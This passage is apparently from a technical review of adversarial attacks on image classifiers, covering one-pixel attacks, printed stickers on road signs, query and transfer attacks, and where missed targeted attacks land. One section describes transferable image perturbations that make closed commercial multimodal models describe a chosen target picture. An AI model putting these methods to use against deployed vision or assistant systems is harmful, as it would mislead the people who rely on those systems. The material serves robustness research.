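| | 1 | Network in Network | 23.2% | 72.9% | 2.9 |
| | 1 | VGG16 | 17.1% | 63.5% | 2.4 |
| | 3 | All-convolutional | 40.6% | 86.5% | 4.2 |
| | 5 | Network in Network | 44.0% | 86.3% | 4.6 |

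On the original images, the untargeted success rate was five to six and a half times the targeted rate. Vulnerable images could usually be misclassified as only one or two other classes, so an attacker with a fixed target mostly failed even on those images.

The Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 contains images with added noise, rotation and blur, and Su and colleagues included some that the networks already misclassified. They also gave the search a larger population and more iterations than on the original set, so the Kaggle rates are a poor guide to clean images. The Kaggle results for the all-convolutional network still allow a fairly direct comparison of one-pixel and three-pixel attacks. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate by a quarter and doubled the targeted rate. The targeted attack gained more partly because the untargeted attack had less room to improve.

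The move from three pixels to five is harder to interpret because the results table lists Network in Network as the network used in the five-pixel test, while the description of the experiment lists the all-convolutional network.

Some images were far more vulnerable than average. In one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel could produce any of the other nine classes, each with nearly 100% confidence. The five degrees of freedom in a one-pixel change can therefore be enough to reach every target on a particular image, though they usually aren't.

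Su and colleagues also compared differential evolution with a random choice of pixels and colours. The random search achieved untargeted success rates of 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% on the three Kaggle networks. On the first two, many different pixels must have been able to change the class, which fits the idea that an untargeted attack often needs little precision. On VGG16, however, the evolutionary search found four times as many successes as the random one. The comparison did not include a random targeted search.

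A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), changed more pixels and raised the untargeted success rates to between 61% and 78% on three CIFAR-10 networks. On AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, the rate was 32%, twice the 16% that Su and colleagues obtained with one pixel.

The count of adjustable numbers only partly explains these differences. In tests by Jere and colleagues on VGG16 and CIFAR-10, a single-coloured curve succeeded on 75.8% of images, while the one-pixel attack succeeded on 5.6%, despite a query limit eight times as high. Ten numbers define a curve and five define a single pixel, but the curve covers about 39 pixels, so each of its numbers can affect the logits much more.

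### Translucent dots on a camera lens

An attack with only a few adjustable settings can also change a large part of the image. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed dots on a transparent sticker and placed it over a camera lens. The dots were so close to the lens that each appeared in the picture as a faint, blurry spot. The researchers photographed real dots and set the size, opacity and softness of their simulated dots to match. With those fixed, the attacker could choose only each dot's position (two coordinates) and one of ten colours, which gave 18 settings for six dots.

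The dots also had to be universal, meaning that one pattern had to work on all images of the source class. Li and colleagues searched for this pattern one dot at a time, trying 2,025 positions in all ten colours and keeping the best combination. They cycled through the dots until the loss stopped improving, then refined the positions using gradients.

The table shows how a ResNet-50 classified ImageNet test images before and after researchers digitally added six dots. The last two rows are averages over randomly selected classes.

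| Source and target | Correct before | Correct after | Target after | Other before | Other after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard to mouse | 85% | 48% | 36% | 15% | 16% |
| Street sign to guitar pick | 64% | 32% | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| Street sign to 50 classes | 64% | 18% | 33% | 36% | 49% |
| 50 classes to 50 others | 74% | 42% | 31% | 26% | 27% |

The attack has only 18 settings, yet it reached a random target out of 1,000 possible classes on 31% of images. This is evidence that so few numbers can control the output. Jere and colleagues used a similar number of settings for their coloured lines, 14 for two lines and 21 for three, but their targeted search failed on ImageNet.

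Two differences could explain this. The search for the dots was much more thorough and could use gradients for the final adjustment. The dots were also large, with a radius of about 40 pixels, so each could tint about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The attack tightly restricted the number, colour and opacity of the dots, but not their area.

In three of the four rows, the share of images in other wrong classes hardly changed, so on balance the images that left the correct class went to the target. Li and colleagues didn't run an attack whose only aim was to avoid the correct class, so these results don't measure the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. The street signs show that such an attack could have done better than some of the targeted ones. Dots aimed at guitar pick left 32% of the signs correctly classified, while dots aimed at random targets left only 18% on average.

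The share of keyboards classified as a mouse rose from 27.9% with one dot to 38.2% with seven and 49.6% with ten. A mouse is probably an easy target, because photographs of keyboards often include one.

Relaxing the limits on the dots' appearance also raised success. When the attacker could choose any colour, radius, opacity and softness, one pattern made the classifier label 83% of street signs as a projector. Each dot had eight adjustable numbers instead of three, and some became quite opaque. The target class also changed, so Li and colleagues didn't isolate how much each change contributed.

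Finally, they attached printed stickers to a camera and filmed real objects from different angles and distances. The classifier output the target class in 43% to 61% of the frames, depending on the pair of classes, and some wrong class in 67% to 81%. Each video showed one object in 1,000 frames, so these rates don't estimate how often the sticker would work on other objects.

### Stickers on road signs and household objects

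The best-known successes of small targeted attacks have the same limitation. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers produced that label in 66.67% of test images when arranged to resemble graffiti, and in 100% when arranged to resemble abstract art. They tested each design on 15 photographs of one sign, taken from different distances and angles.

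The researchers first let the attack change the whole surface of the sign, but penalised the total change so that it concentrated on the most sensitive regions. They then placed the stickers in those regions and optimised the pattern on the stickers. They averaged the loss over many photographs of the sign and included a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

The table gives the rates for some of their tests. The untargeted column includes every photograph that the classifier got wrong, whether or not it output the target. All the attacks were targeted, so an attack designed only to avoid the correct class might have scored higher.

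| Object and target | Classifier | Photographs | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop to 45 mph, graffiti stickers | US signs | 15 | 67% | 73% |
| Stop to 45 mph, art stickers | US signs | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop to speed limit 80, art stickers | German signs | 15 | 80% | 87% |
| Right turn to stop, altered arrow | US signs | 15 | 73% | 100% |
| Microwave to phone, one sticker | Inception v3 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
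| Coffee mug to cash machine, one sticker | Inception v3 | 14 | 71% | 100% |

The gaps between targeted and untargeted success are mostly modest, but not simply because the attacks were easy. Each pattern had to work from many viewpoints, while an ordinary digital attack has to work on only one fixed image. The right-turn attack was especially constrained because Eykholt and colleagues changed only the arrow and kept the changes faint. All four of its misses were still assigned to wrong classes, three of them to "added lane", another warning sign. All four misses with the mug were classified as a pitcher.

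The researchers also filmed the altered stop signs from a moving car. With the art stickers, the US classifier output the target in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The attack on the German classifier succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each of the photographs above by hand so that the sign was positioned as the attack expected. When they cropped the images partly at random, the targeted rate of the art stickers fell from 100% to 70% on the US classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German one. The untargeted rate fell from 100% to 90% on the US classifier and rose to 100% on the German one.

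This supports the second explanation for why targeted line drawings failed, that reaching a chosen class requires more precision than just changing the class. The evidence is limited because it comes from one sticker design per classifier, and because random cropping moves the whole sign rather than one part of the pattern.

### Patches and spectacle frames

Li and colleagues describe a small printed patch, made by Tom Brown and colleagues in 2017, that caused a classifier to label an object a toaster when the patch was placed next to it. The attack is targeted, covers only part of the picture and works on many objects, but the attacker can choose the colour of every pixel in the patch. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, over 150 times the number of coordinates that define 12 black lines. It can contain colours, edges and textures associated with the target, while a black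 line can do little more than darken or cover what is already there.

The toaster patch also had only one target, so its success shows that an attacker can reach some chosen class, but not that every class would be equally easy to reach.

In face recognition, avoiding being identified as oneself is an untargeted attack, and impersonating a particular person is a targeted one. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues confined their changes to a pattern printed on the frames of a pair of glasses. Eykholt and colleagues describe these attacks as successful, but under fairly stable conditions, with little change in pose, distance or lighting. Glasses leave most of the face visible, but the frames, like a patch, give the attacker a whole surface to colour.

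### What a small area allows

The sticker attacks could have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with area, including unrestricted colours, large changes to each pixel, few classes and convenient targets.

The stickers on the stop sign were black and white, so a free choice of colour isn't essential. A small number of classes, such as the 17 in the classifier for US signs, may help, but it isn't essential either. On Inception v3, which has 1,000 classes, single stickers reached the chosen class in 90% and 71% of photographs.

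The choice of target is harder to rule out. In the sticker tests, Eykholt and colleagues report only one target for each combination of object and classifier, so nobody can calculate from them how often a random target would work. When Jere and colleagues tested targeted lines on CIFAR-10, the average number of queries ranged from 677 (dog to cat) to 6,393 (car to deer), so a well-chosen target could make a large difference. But hand-picking can't explain why the translucent dots and the freely patterned lines sometimes reached random targets.

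Large changes to individual pixels also matter, since a sticker so faint that the camera barely registered it would have little effect. But they can't make up for too little control over where and how the changes occur. Black lines allow very large changes, and the one-pixel attack, which allows the largest possible change to its pixel, usually misses its target.

The remaining factor is the pattern. Carlini and Wagner's L₀ attack limits only the number of altered pixels, so it can choose which pixels to change and give each a different valid colour. On ImageNet it needed an average of 410 pixels to reach a random target, less than half a percent of an Inception v3 image. The three straight lines used by Jere and colleagues covered about twice that share, 0.9% of an ImageNet image, but they had only 21 adjustable numbers, and the targeted search failed.

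| Attack | Images | Share of pixels | Adjustable numbers | Targeted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 5 | 4–6% |
| One coloured line | CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 7 | 61% |
| Six translucent dots | ImageNet | up to about 60% | 18 | 31% |
| Two or three coloured lines | ImageNet | 0.6–0.9% | 14–21 | search failed |
| Four lines, any value per pixel | ImageNet | 1.9% | about 2,800 | 96% |

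These attacks also differed in their networks, search methods and access to gradients, so we can't determine the precise effect of each limit from the table. But area alone can't explain the results. On ImageNet, the attack that covered the most pixels had a much lower targeted success rate than the one that could freely set thousands of values on less than 2% of the pixels.

When an attack can change only a small area, a chosen class is still harder to reach than the nearest one. Based on Carlini and Wagner's averages on ImageNet, a limit of 100 pixels would usually allow an untargeted attack but prevent a targeted one. With a limit of a few thousand pixels, targeted attacks would usually succeed for randomly chosen classes too. A sticker of that size can succeed where a dozen black lines fail, because its pattern can be fitted to the target pixel by pixel.

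## Attacks on models whose gradients are hidden

When a classifier's gradients are hidden, the same allowed changes to an image still fool it, but the attacker loses the best guide to finding them. The attacker can use two substitutes. In a **query attack**, the attacker sends images to the hidden model and learns from its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters the image to fool a **surrogate**, a model whose gradients are available, and hopes that the hidden model will assign the same label.

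The limit on perturbation size is unlikely to explain most failures of targeted transfer attacks. With access to gradients, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L∞ change of 0.006 to reach a random target on ImageNet. Transfer attacks are often allowed a change of 16/255, or about 0.063, which is about ten times as large, and many still miss most of their targets. The comparison is inexact because the networks differ.

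### Starting a search from labels alone

*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduces qFool, an attack on models that return only the output class. The untargeted version adds random noise until the model misclassifies the image, then reduces the noise until the image lies on the boundary of the source class's region. From there it tries many small random changes and averages them, weighting each by +1 if the image is still misclassified and −1 if it returns to the source class. This average estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack then returns to the original image and moves in that direction until the class changes, which usually gives a smaller perturbation and a better starting point for the next round.

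An attacker who sees only labels can use them to estimate the gradient only near a decision boundary. Elsewhere, small random changes to the input all produce the same label, so their average points in a random direction.

Random noise almost never produces a class chosen in advance, so a targeted attack needs an image that the model already assigns to the target class. The attack blends this image with the original and looks for the blend closest to the original that the model still assigns to the target. That blend may still be too far from the original to treat the class boundary as flat. The attack therefore has to follow the boundary in short steps, estimating a new direction at each one.

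Under a norm budget, both targeted and untargeted attacks can start with a change that is too large and shrink it until it fits. A limit on the shape of the change can rule this out for the targeted attack. For example, an attacker who may only draw lines on the image can't blend it with a photograph of the target, because the resulting change wouldn't be a line drawing. An untargeted attacker can still try random lines until the label changes, much as Su and colleagues' random search did with single pixels, but a targeted attacker has no drawing already known to produce the target label. A patch is less restrictive because the attacker can paste a picture of the target object into it.

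### The cost in queries

Liu and colleagues compared untargeted qFool with white-box attacks on 50 ImageNet photographs, using about 10,000 queries per photograph. The table gives the ratio of the L₂ size of qFool's changes to that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, calculated from the mean squared errors.

| Network | All directions | Slowly varying patterns only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
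| ResNet-50 | 21 | 14 |
| Inception-v3 | 28 | 24 |

DeepFool made changes of roughly the same size as Carlini and Wagner's with about 20 gradient computations, so 20 gradients helped the attacker more than 10,000 labels did. Geometry explains part of this difference. If the boundary were flat, the direction estimated from 10,000 random changes to a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would have a cosine of about 0.2 with the best direction, so the image would have to move about five times as far as it would in the best direction.

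The last column shows that restricting an attack to slowly varying patterns can help when gradients are hidden. The smallest successful change under this restriction can't be smaller than the smallest one overall, but the attack found smaller changes with it because the same number of queries gives a better estimate when there are fewer directions to explore.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a targeted attack that makes VGG-19 classify a cardoon (a plant like an artichoke) as a vase. After 50,000 queries, the mean squared error was 0.00044, compared with 0.0000116 for untargeted attacks on the same network after about 10,000. The targeted change was therefore six times as large in L₂ terms, despite five times as many queries. When the attacks used slowly varying patterns, the targeted change was about four times as large as the untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner's white-box ratio on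 ImageNet was 3.0, so hiding the gradients may widen the gap, but one image isn't enough to establish by how much.

Another test shows how much the size of the change depends on the search. Liu and colleagues attacked one picture of a school bus, aiming at three classes and starting from three different pictures of each. The starting picture doesn't affect the smallest possible change that reaches a class. Yet after about 100,000 queries, the mean squared error for sunflower ranged from 0.00036 to 0.00089, so at least two of the three searches were still well above the minimum. The starting picture whose pixels differed most from the bus led to the smallest change of the three.

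Real services may not allow so many queries. Liu and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision with 500 queries for one image and 1,500 for another, but both attacks were untargeted. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) regards fewer than 1,000 queries as realistic and proposes a targeted attack for that range. With so few labels, the attacker learns little about the boundary, so the attack first uses the edges in the image to move quickly towards the source image. It outperforms four earlier targeted attacks that rely more on the geometry of the boundary.

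A tight perturbation budget can also make a better search less useful. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares a new untargeted attack with an older one, both using only the model's output labels. When queries are scarce, the new attack's lead in success rate grows with the L∞ budget. When more queries are available, the new attack remains ahead at most budgets, but at the smallest, 0.01, it needs slightly more queries on average than the older one.

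Attackers can combine queries with surrogates. The ensemble search described earlier needed only about one or two attempts per image on average, so the attacker did most of the search on models they could inspect.

### Why a change transfers without its target

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a surrogate classifies it as a truck. The hidden model gives the same altered image different logits:

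| Model | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 4 | 7 | 5 | 11 | truck |
| Hidden model | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 | dog |

Neither model still classifies the image as a cat, so the untargeted attack transfers. The surrogate outputs truck but the hidden model outputs dog, because the perturbation raised truck's logit less and dog's more on the hidden model. Two accurate models can rely on much of the same evidence for a cat, so a change that destroys this evidence can make both misclassify the image. A targeted attack transfers only if the target's logit also exceeds those of all the other wrong classes on the hidden model, whose boundaries between those classes may be in different places.

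Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, attribute the poor transfer of targeted attacks to their reliance on the surrogate's class boundaries. Projected gradient descent on VGG19 reached the target class on 95.67% of images for VGG19 itself, but on only 0.20% to 0.31% for four other networks. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), targeted attacks transferred 2% of the time on average, and no source image exceeded 60%. Even untargeted attacks rarely transferred 80% of the time or more.

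Comparing targeted and untargeted transfer rates requires care because their denominators can differ. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) defines the untargeted transfer rate as the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the hidden model. It defines the targeted transfer rate as the share of images reaching the target on the surrogate that also reach it on the hidden model. Suppose that 90 of 100 altered images fool the surrogate and 45 of those also fool the hidden model, while 60 reach the target on the surrogate and 40 of those also reach it on the hidden model. The untargeted transfer rate is 50% and the targeted one is 67%, even though fewer images reach the target on both models than fool both. Dividing both counts by all 100 images gives rates that can be compared directly, 45% untargeted and 40% targeted.

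Targeted attacks on speech recognition seldom transfer, and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) hypothesises that this is because transfer gets worse as the target becomes more specific. A targeted attack on CIFAR-10 has ten possible labels, while one that makes a speech recogniser output five English words has about 10^26 possible sequences.

### The logit loss and longer optimisation

Li, Deng and colleagues designed one of the first losses specifically for targeted transfer in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020). They attacked five ImageNet networks at once, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 20 steps, and tested the images on a sixth. With cross-entropy loss and random resizing at each step, the attack reached the target on 81.2% of images for the five networks together, but on only 29.1% for the sixth.

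Li and colleagues attributed the poor transfer of targeted attacks partly to cross-entropy's shrinking gradient. Their attack used momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one. As the new gradients shrank, the old ones dominated, and successive steps went in nearly the same direction. The researchers replaced cross-entropy with a distance whose gradient grows near the target, and added a second loss that pushes the image away from its source class. The targeted transfer rate rose to 38.0%.

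The first of these changes increased the number of images that the sixth network classified as the target, but also the number it still classified correctly. Targeted transfer therefore improved while untargeted transfer got worse, until the second loss moved the images further from the source class.

Attacking several networks at once seems to help a lot. When Naseer and colleagues ran the same method on VGG19 alone, it made other networks predict the target class on only 1.8% to 4.6% of images, though the networks and targets also differed. Transfer to networks trained on attacked images was harder still. Li and colleagues' best version reached the target 8.4% to 18.1% of the time on three such networks.

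Naseer and colleagues trained a separate network for each target class, without relying on the surrogate's class boundaries. Each network learned to alter images so that the surrogate's outputs for them had the same distribution as its outputs for real pictures of the target. This raised the targeted transfer rate from VGG19 to a wider network to 32.63%, about 16 times the rate of the best attack that optimised each image separately. But each target class required 1,300 pictures and a new training run.

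Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that a targeted attack needing no extra training or data outperformed methods that trained a model for each target. The attack used the logit loss, which raises the target's logit, and ran for more steps than was usual. Earlier researchers had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, as was common for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly, but targeted attacks continue to improve for much longer.

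Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy to saturation, which shrinks the gradient of cross-entropy but not that of the logit loss. This may be only part of the reason, because the gradient's size has little effect on an attack that uses only its signs. The gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy lowers the logits of the non-target classes that the surrogate scores highest, and these may be different classes on the hidden model. That could also explain why Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the target's logit with the highest other logit, transferred consistently worse than the logit loss.

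Randomly resizing and padding the image substantially improved the transfer of targeted attacks when used alone, while two other common techniques, momentum and gradient smoothing, each made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that random variation keeps the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

Targeted attacks remain hard to transfer between some pairs of networks even after longer runs. In *Logit Margin Matters*, the targeted transfer rate of the logit loss for one pair rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For another pair, the rates were 3.1%, 8.6% and 10.9%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) shows how much the rate varies between pairs for random targets under cross-entropy, both before and after fine-tuning the altered images with its method.

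| Surrogate | Hidden model | Cross-entropy | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG16 | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 3.9% | 13.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 19.0% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | 11.3% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 2.3% | 16.2% |

Attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks transferred in the opposite direction, so the similarity of the two networks can't be the only factor. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still lists vanishing gradients among the difficulties specific to targeted transfer.

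### Adding a picture of the target

If models disagree about class boundaries but recognise the same objects, adding a recognisable target object should help an attack transfer. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues tested this in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) by using an image generator to put a second object in the background of a picture. They combined 20 subjects with 30 target classes and used the gradients of a ResNet-50 to steer the images. They counted an attack as successful if the target was among the model's five most likely classes, which is easier to achieve than making it the top prediction.

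Without an extra object in the background, the attack succeeded on 98.0% of images for ResNet-50 but on an average of 2.17% for the hidden models. Adding an object of the target class raised the success rate on the hidden models to between 34% and 55%, depending on how the researchers built and altered the scene. Adding an object of another class raised it to only between 3% and 7%.

These images differ from the original photograph by more than a small perturbation, and a model that recognises a zebra in the background is partly right. Jiang and colleagues asked people to choose the main subject, and the majority chose the original one in 5,398 of 5,400 images. They also checked that the added object alone was usually not enough to make ResNet-50 predict the target, by counting only images for which the target wasn't already among its top five classes. Their main results don't apply this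 check to the hidden models, so some of the transfer may be ordinary recognition of the added object.

### Attacks on multimodal models

Multimodal models answer questions about images in free text, so there is no fixed list of classes to target. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a target picture instead. Their attack alters a source image, within a budget of 16/255, until several openly available image encoders represent it much as they represent the target picture. It matches both the whole image and groups of smaller regions. The researchers then tested the altered images on models that were not used to create them.

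Each model described the altered image and the target image in up to 25 words, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as success. On 1,000 image pairs, the attack's average success rate was 86.3% for six open models and 75.0% for six commercial ones. In a later test on five newer commercial models, the average was 66.7%, with individual rates from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

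These success rates can't be compared directly with those for targeted attacks on classifiers, because matching a description is a different test from reaching a class. The scoring instructions allow a score of 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or omit details. Two descriptions of a dog could therefore match even if the dogs were different breeds, which ImageNet treats as separate classes. The attack also doesn't have to make a target class outscore 999 others. The rates don't show how often an untargeted attack would succeed, either.

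Some of the same techniques still help. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, varying the image's brightness and colour during the attack raised the average success rate on the commercial models from 67.5% to 85.5%. Increasing the steps from 100 to 300 raised it from 69.5% to 85.5%, but further steps brought no improvement on average.

Jia and colleagues also examined whether attacks succeed more often when the source and target pictures are alike. They measured similarity with CLIP, which represents images and text in a common space. The average similarity was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones on the commercial models, and 0.474 and 0.466 on the open ones. Successful attacks had the higher average on all 12 models, by at most 0.015. The researchers report an association and do not claim that similarity causes success. They used the same 1,000 pairs for every model, so the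 agreement among the 12 models is weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments would provide.

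## Which class the image lands in when the target is missed

A targeted attack that misses can leave the image in its source class or move it into a third class. Khachaturov and colleagues noticed that their line drawings often moved images into a third class similar in meaning to the target. In their example, an image aimed at tarantula might end up as a barn spider. They call this observation anecdotal and give no count.

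Much more evidence supports a different pattern, in which the third class resembles the source. An attack meant to get a photograph of a beagle classified as a tarantula might get it classified as a foxhound instead. This suggests that the attack barely moved the image out of its source class, whereas a result of barn spider would suggest that it moved the image most of the way to the target.

### How often the image stays near its source

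Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They altered the photographs to make one network output a selected class, then tested them on the other networks. This gave 289,244 successful transfers, or about 15 per photograph. They call a transfer untargeted if the second network outputs neither the selected class nor the correct one. Because targeted transfer is rare, most of the 289,244 transfers should be attacks that missed their target.

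In 71.1% of cases, the second network assigned the altered image to one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. One of those five is the source class, so four of the 999 wrong classes accounted for all of these cases. The two highest-ranked wrong classes accounted for 59.6% of all cases.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used the WordNet hierarchy to count how often an image stayed in its source class's group. The table compares some of their results with the rate expected from picking a wrong class at random, which equals the share of wrong classes in that group.

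| Source's group | Classes | Stayed in the group | Random wrong class | Landed in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% | 72.2% |
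| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Canines make up 13% of the classes, but images of canines were still classified as canines 85% of the time. They also supplied a disproportionate share of the data, with 21 successful transfers per photograph compared with 12 for birds. This may be because a dog can be mistaken for so many similar breeds.

Carlini and Wagner's attack produced 40% of the successful transfers, and projected gradient descent produced the other 60% with an L∞ budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255 for transfer attacks. The researchers chose this budget to obtain many transfers, so the results may not describe attacks with a tight budget. However, the budget probably didn't create the pattern, because Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the L₂ size of the change, put almost the same share of images in the top five (70.5%, against 71.5% for projected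 gradient descent). The stopping rule may matter more, because the researchers checked each image after every step and stopped once the attack succeeded, which favours the first class the image enters after leaving the source.

Similar patterns appear with smaller budgets and fewer classes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) ran an untargeted attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The network classified almost half of the dog images as cats and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would put about 11% in each.

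In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) compared such errors with those networks make on unaltered images. They grouped the classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, and those of CIFAR-100 into its 20 standard categories. The table gives the share of misclassified images that stayed in the correct group, before and after an untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255. They gave the chance level as 50% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100.

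| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| On attacked images | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES (another robust method) | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

For the TRADES network on CIFAR-10, about 77% of errors stayed within the group, with or without an attack. Ordinary errors therefore also tend to land near the source class, and an attack seems to produce many more of the mistakes the network already tends to make.

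The percentages describe only the images that the network got wrong, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an attacked image is "just as ineffective as an unperturbed one" at causing errors between groups. Suppose a network misclassifies 15% of unaltered images and 45% of attacked ones, and 77% of the errors stay within the group in both cases. Errors between groups then triple, from about 3.5% of all images to about 10.4%.

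### How little is known about landing near the target

Nothing comparable exists for the tarantula example. Ozbulak and colleagues used targeted attacks but measured how close the landing class was to the source, not to the target. To test the claim of Khachaturov and colleagues, someone would have to count how often attacks that miss the target still land in its group. ImageNet has nine arachnid classes. If the target is tarantula and the source isn't an arachnid, a class picked at random from the rest would be an arachnid 0.8% of the time. Even a rate of 10% would be strong evidence of a pull towards the target.

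Individual examples show images landing both near their source class and far from it. When Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn sign to make a classifier see a stop sign, most of the misses were classified as another warning sign, which is close to the source. The untargeted drawings that Khachaturov and colleagues show also mostly landed near their sources: a cockatoo became an albatross, a tree frog a chameleon and a football a football helmet, although a volcano became a sundial.

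Some attacks can't produce near misses because of what they return when they fail. In the tests by Filus and Cruz-Duarte, the share of images that changed class under Carlini and Wagner's attack almost exactly matched the share that reached the target, presumably because the attack returned the unaltered image whenever it missed. A single-step attack always returns an altered image, so most of its failures ended in a third class.

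### A shared part and an individual part

A linear classifier can produce both kinds of near miss. Suppose its classes fall into groups, such as dogs and spiders, and write the weights of class k as

wₖ = g + uₖ,

where g is the average of the weights in the class's group and uₖ is the remainder, which is particular to the class. This is possible for any weights and any grouping, but it is informative only if the members of a group have a lot in common, so that g is large compared with uₖ.

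A change δ to the image alters the logit of class k by g · δ + uₖ · δ. The first term is the same for every class in the group, so the difference between the logits of the target t and another member r of its group changes by only (uₜ − uᵣ) · δ. Pushing the image towards spiders in general, however strongly, does not raise the logit of tarantula relative to that of barn spider.

To see this with numbers, suppose a photograph of a beagle has the logits beagle 12, foxhound 11, barn spider 3 and tarantula 2. An attacker aiming at tarantula can push the image in only one direction. Each unit of the push changes the logits as follows:

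| Class | Shared part | Individual part | Total per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Foxhound | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Barn spider | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Tarantula | +2 | +0.1 | +2.1 |

The push affects the groups strongly and the differences within them only slightly. The next table gives the logits for pushes of various sizes.

| Size of push | Beagle | Foxhound | Barn spider | Tarantula | Output |
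|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 2 | beagle |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 6.2 | foxhound |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 10.4 | barn spider |
| 12 | −6 | 5 | 27 | 27.2 | tarantula |

When the attack misses its target, the image lands in a class close to the source with a budget of 2, and in one close to the target with a budget of 4. At the larger budget, the image lands in barn spider and doesn't reach tarantula until the push exceeds 10, just as A kept the attacker with one direction from reaching B.

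Being able to change the image in more directions helps the attacker far more than pushing harder in one. Suppose the attacker gains a second direction, perpendicular to the first, that raises tarantula's logit by 1 per unit and doesn't change the other logits. The smallest change that gets the image classified as tarantula falls from 10 to about 3.2. An attacker who can adjust every pixel has many such directions, while one who draws a few black lines may have to use the same few coordinates to choose both the group and the class within it.

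If the attacker can't control the individual parts, and those parts favour each class in the group equally often, the chance of hitting the target falls as its group gets larger. ImageNet has nine arachnid classes, so an attack that reaches the arachnids would produce the right one in one case out of nine. It has more than a hundred canine classes, so an attack that reaches the canines would produce the right one less than 1% of the time. The explanation therefore predicts that targets with many relatives are harder to hit exactly, and that more of the misses land in another class of the same group.

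The argument for landing near the source holds only if the similar class's logit is close enough to the source's to make up for their similar weights. When two classes have similar weights, each unit of perturbation closes less of the gap between their logits. By the distance formula, a foxhound class whose logit trails the source's by 1, with a weight difference of length 0.5, is 2 away, while a truck class that trails by 9, with a difference of length 6, is 1.5 away. The top-five results suggest that the condition often holds, since the network had already ranked most of the landing classes just below the source.

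This explanation fits the evidence but remains unproven. The studies of which class the image lands in didn't divide any network's weights into shared and individual parts, or measure how well a restricted attack can control each part. In a neural network, the division would apply to the last layer's weights, which multiply learned features rather than pixels. Those features change in complicated ways as the image changes.

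### Similar targets, distant targets and weak attacks

If the explanation is right, a weak attack should reach a target in the source's own group more often than one in another group, since it doesn't have to overcome the shared part. A strong attack with control over every pixel should reach both. Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested both kinds of target with five attacks on three ImageNet networks. They chose the most and least similar class for each source using WordNet and three language models, including CLIP. The table shows their targeted success rates, averaged over the three networks.

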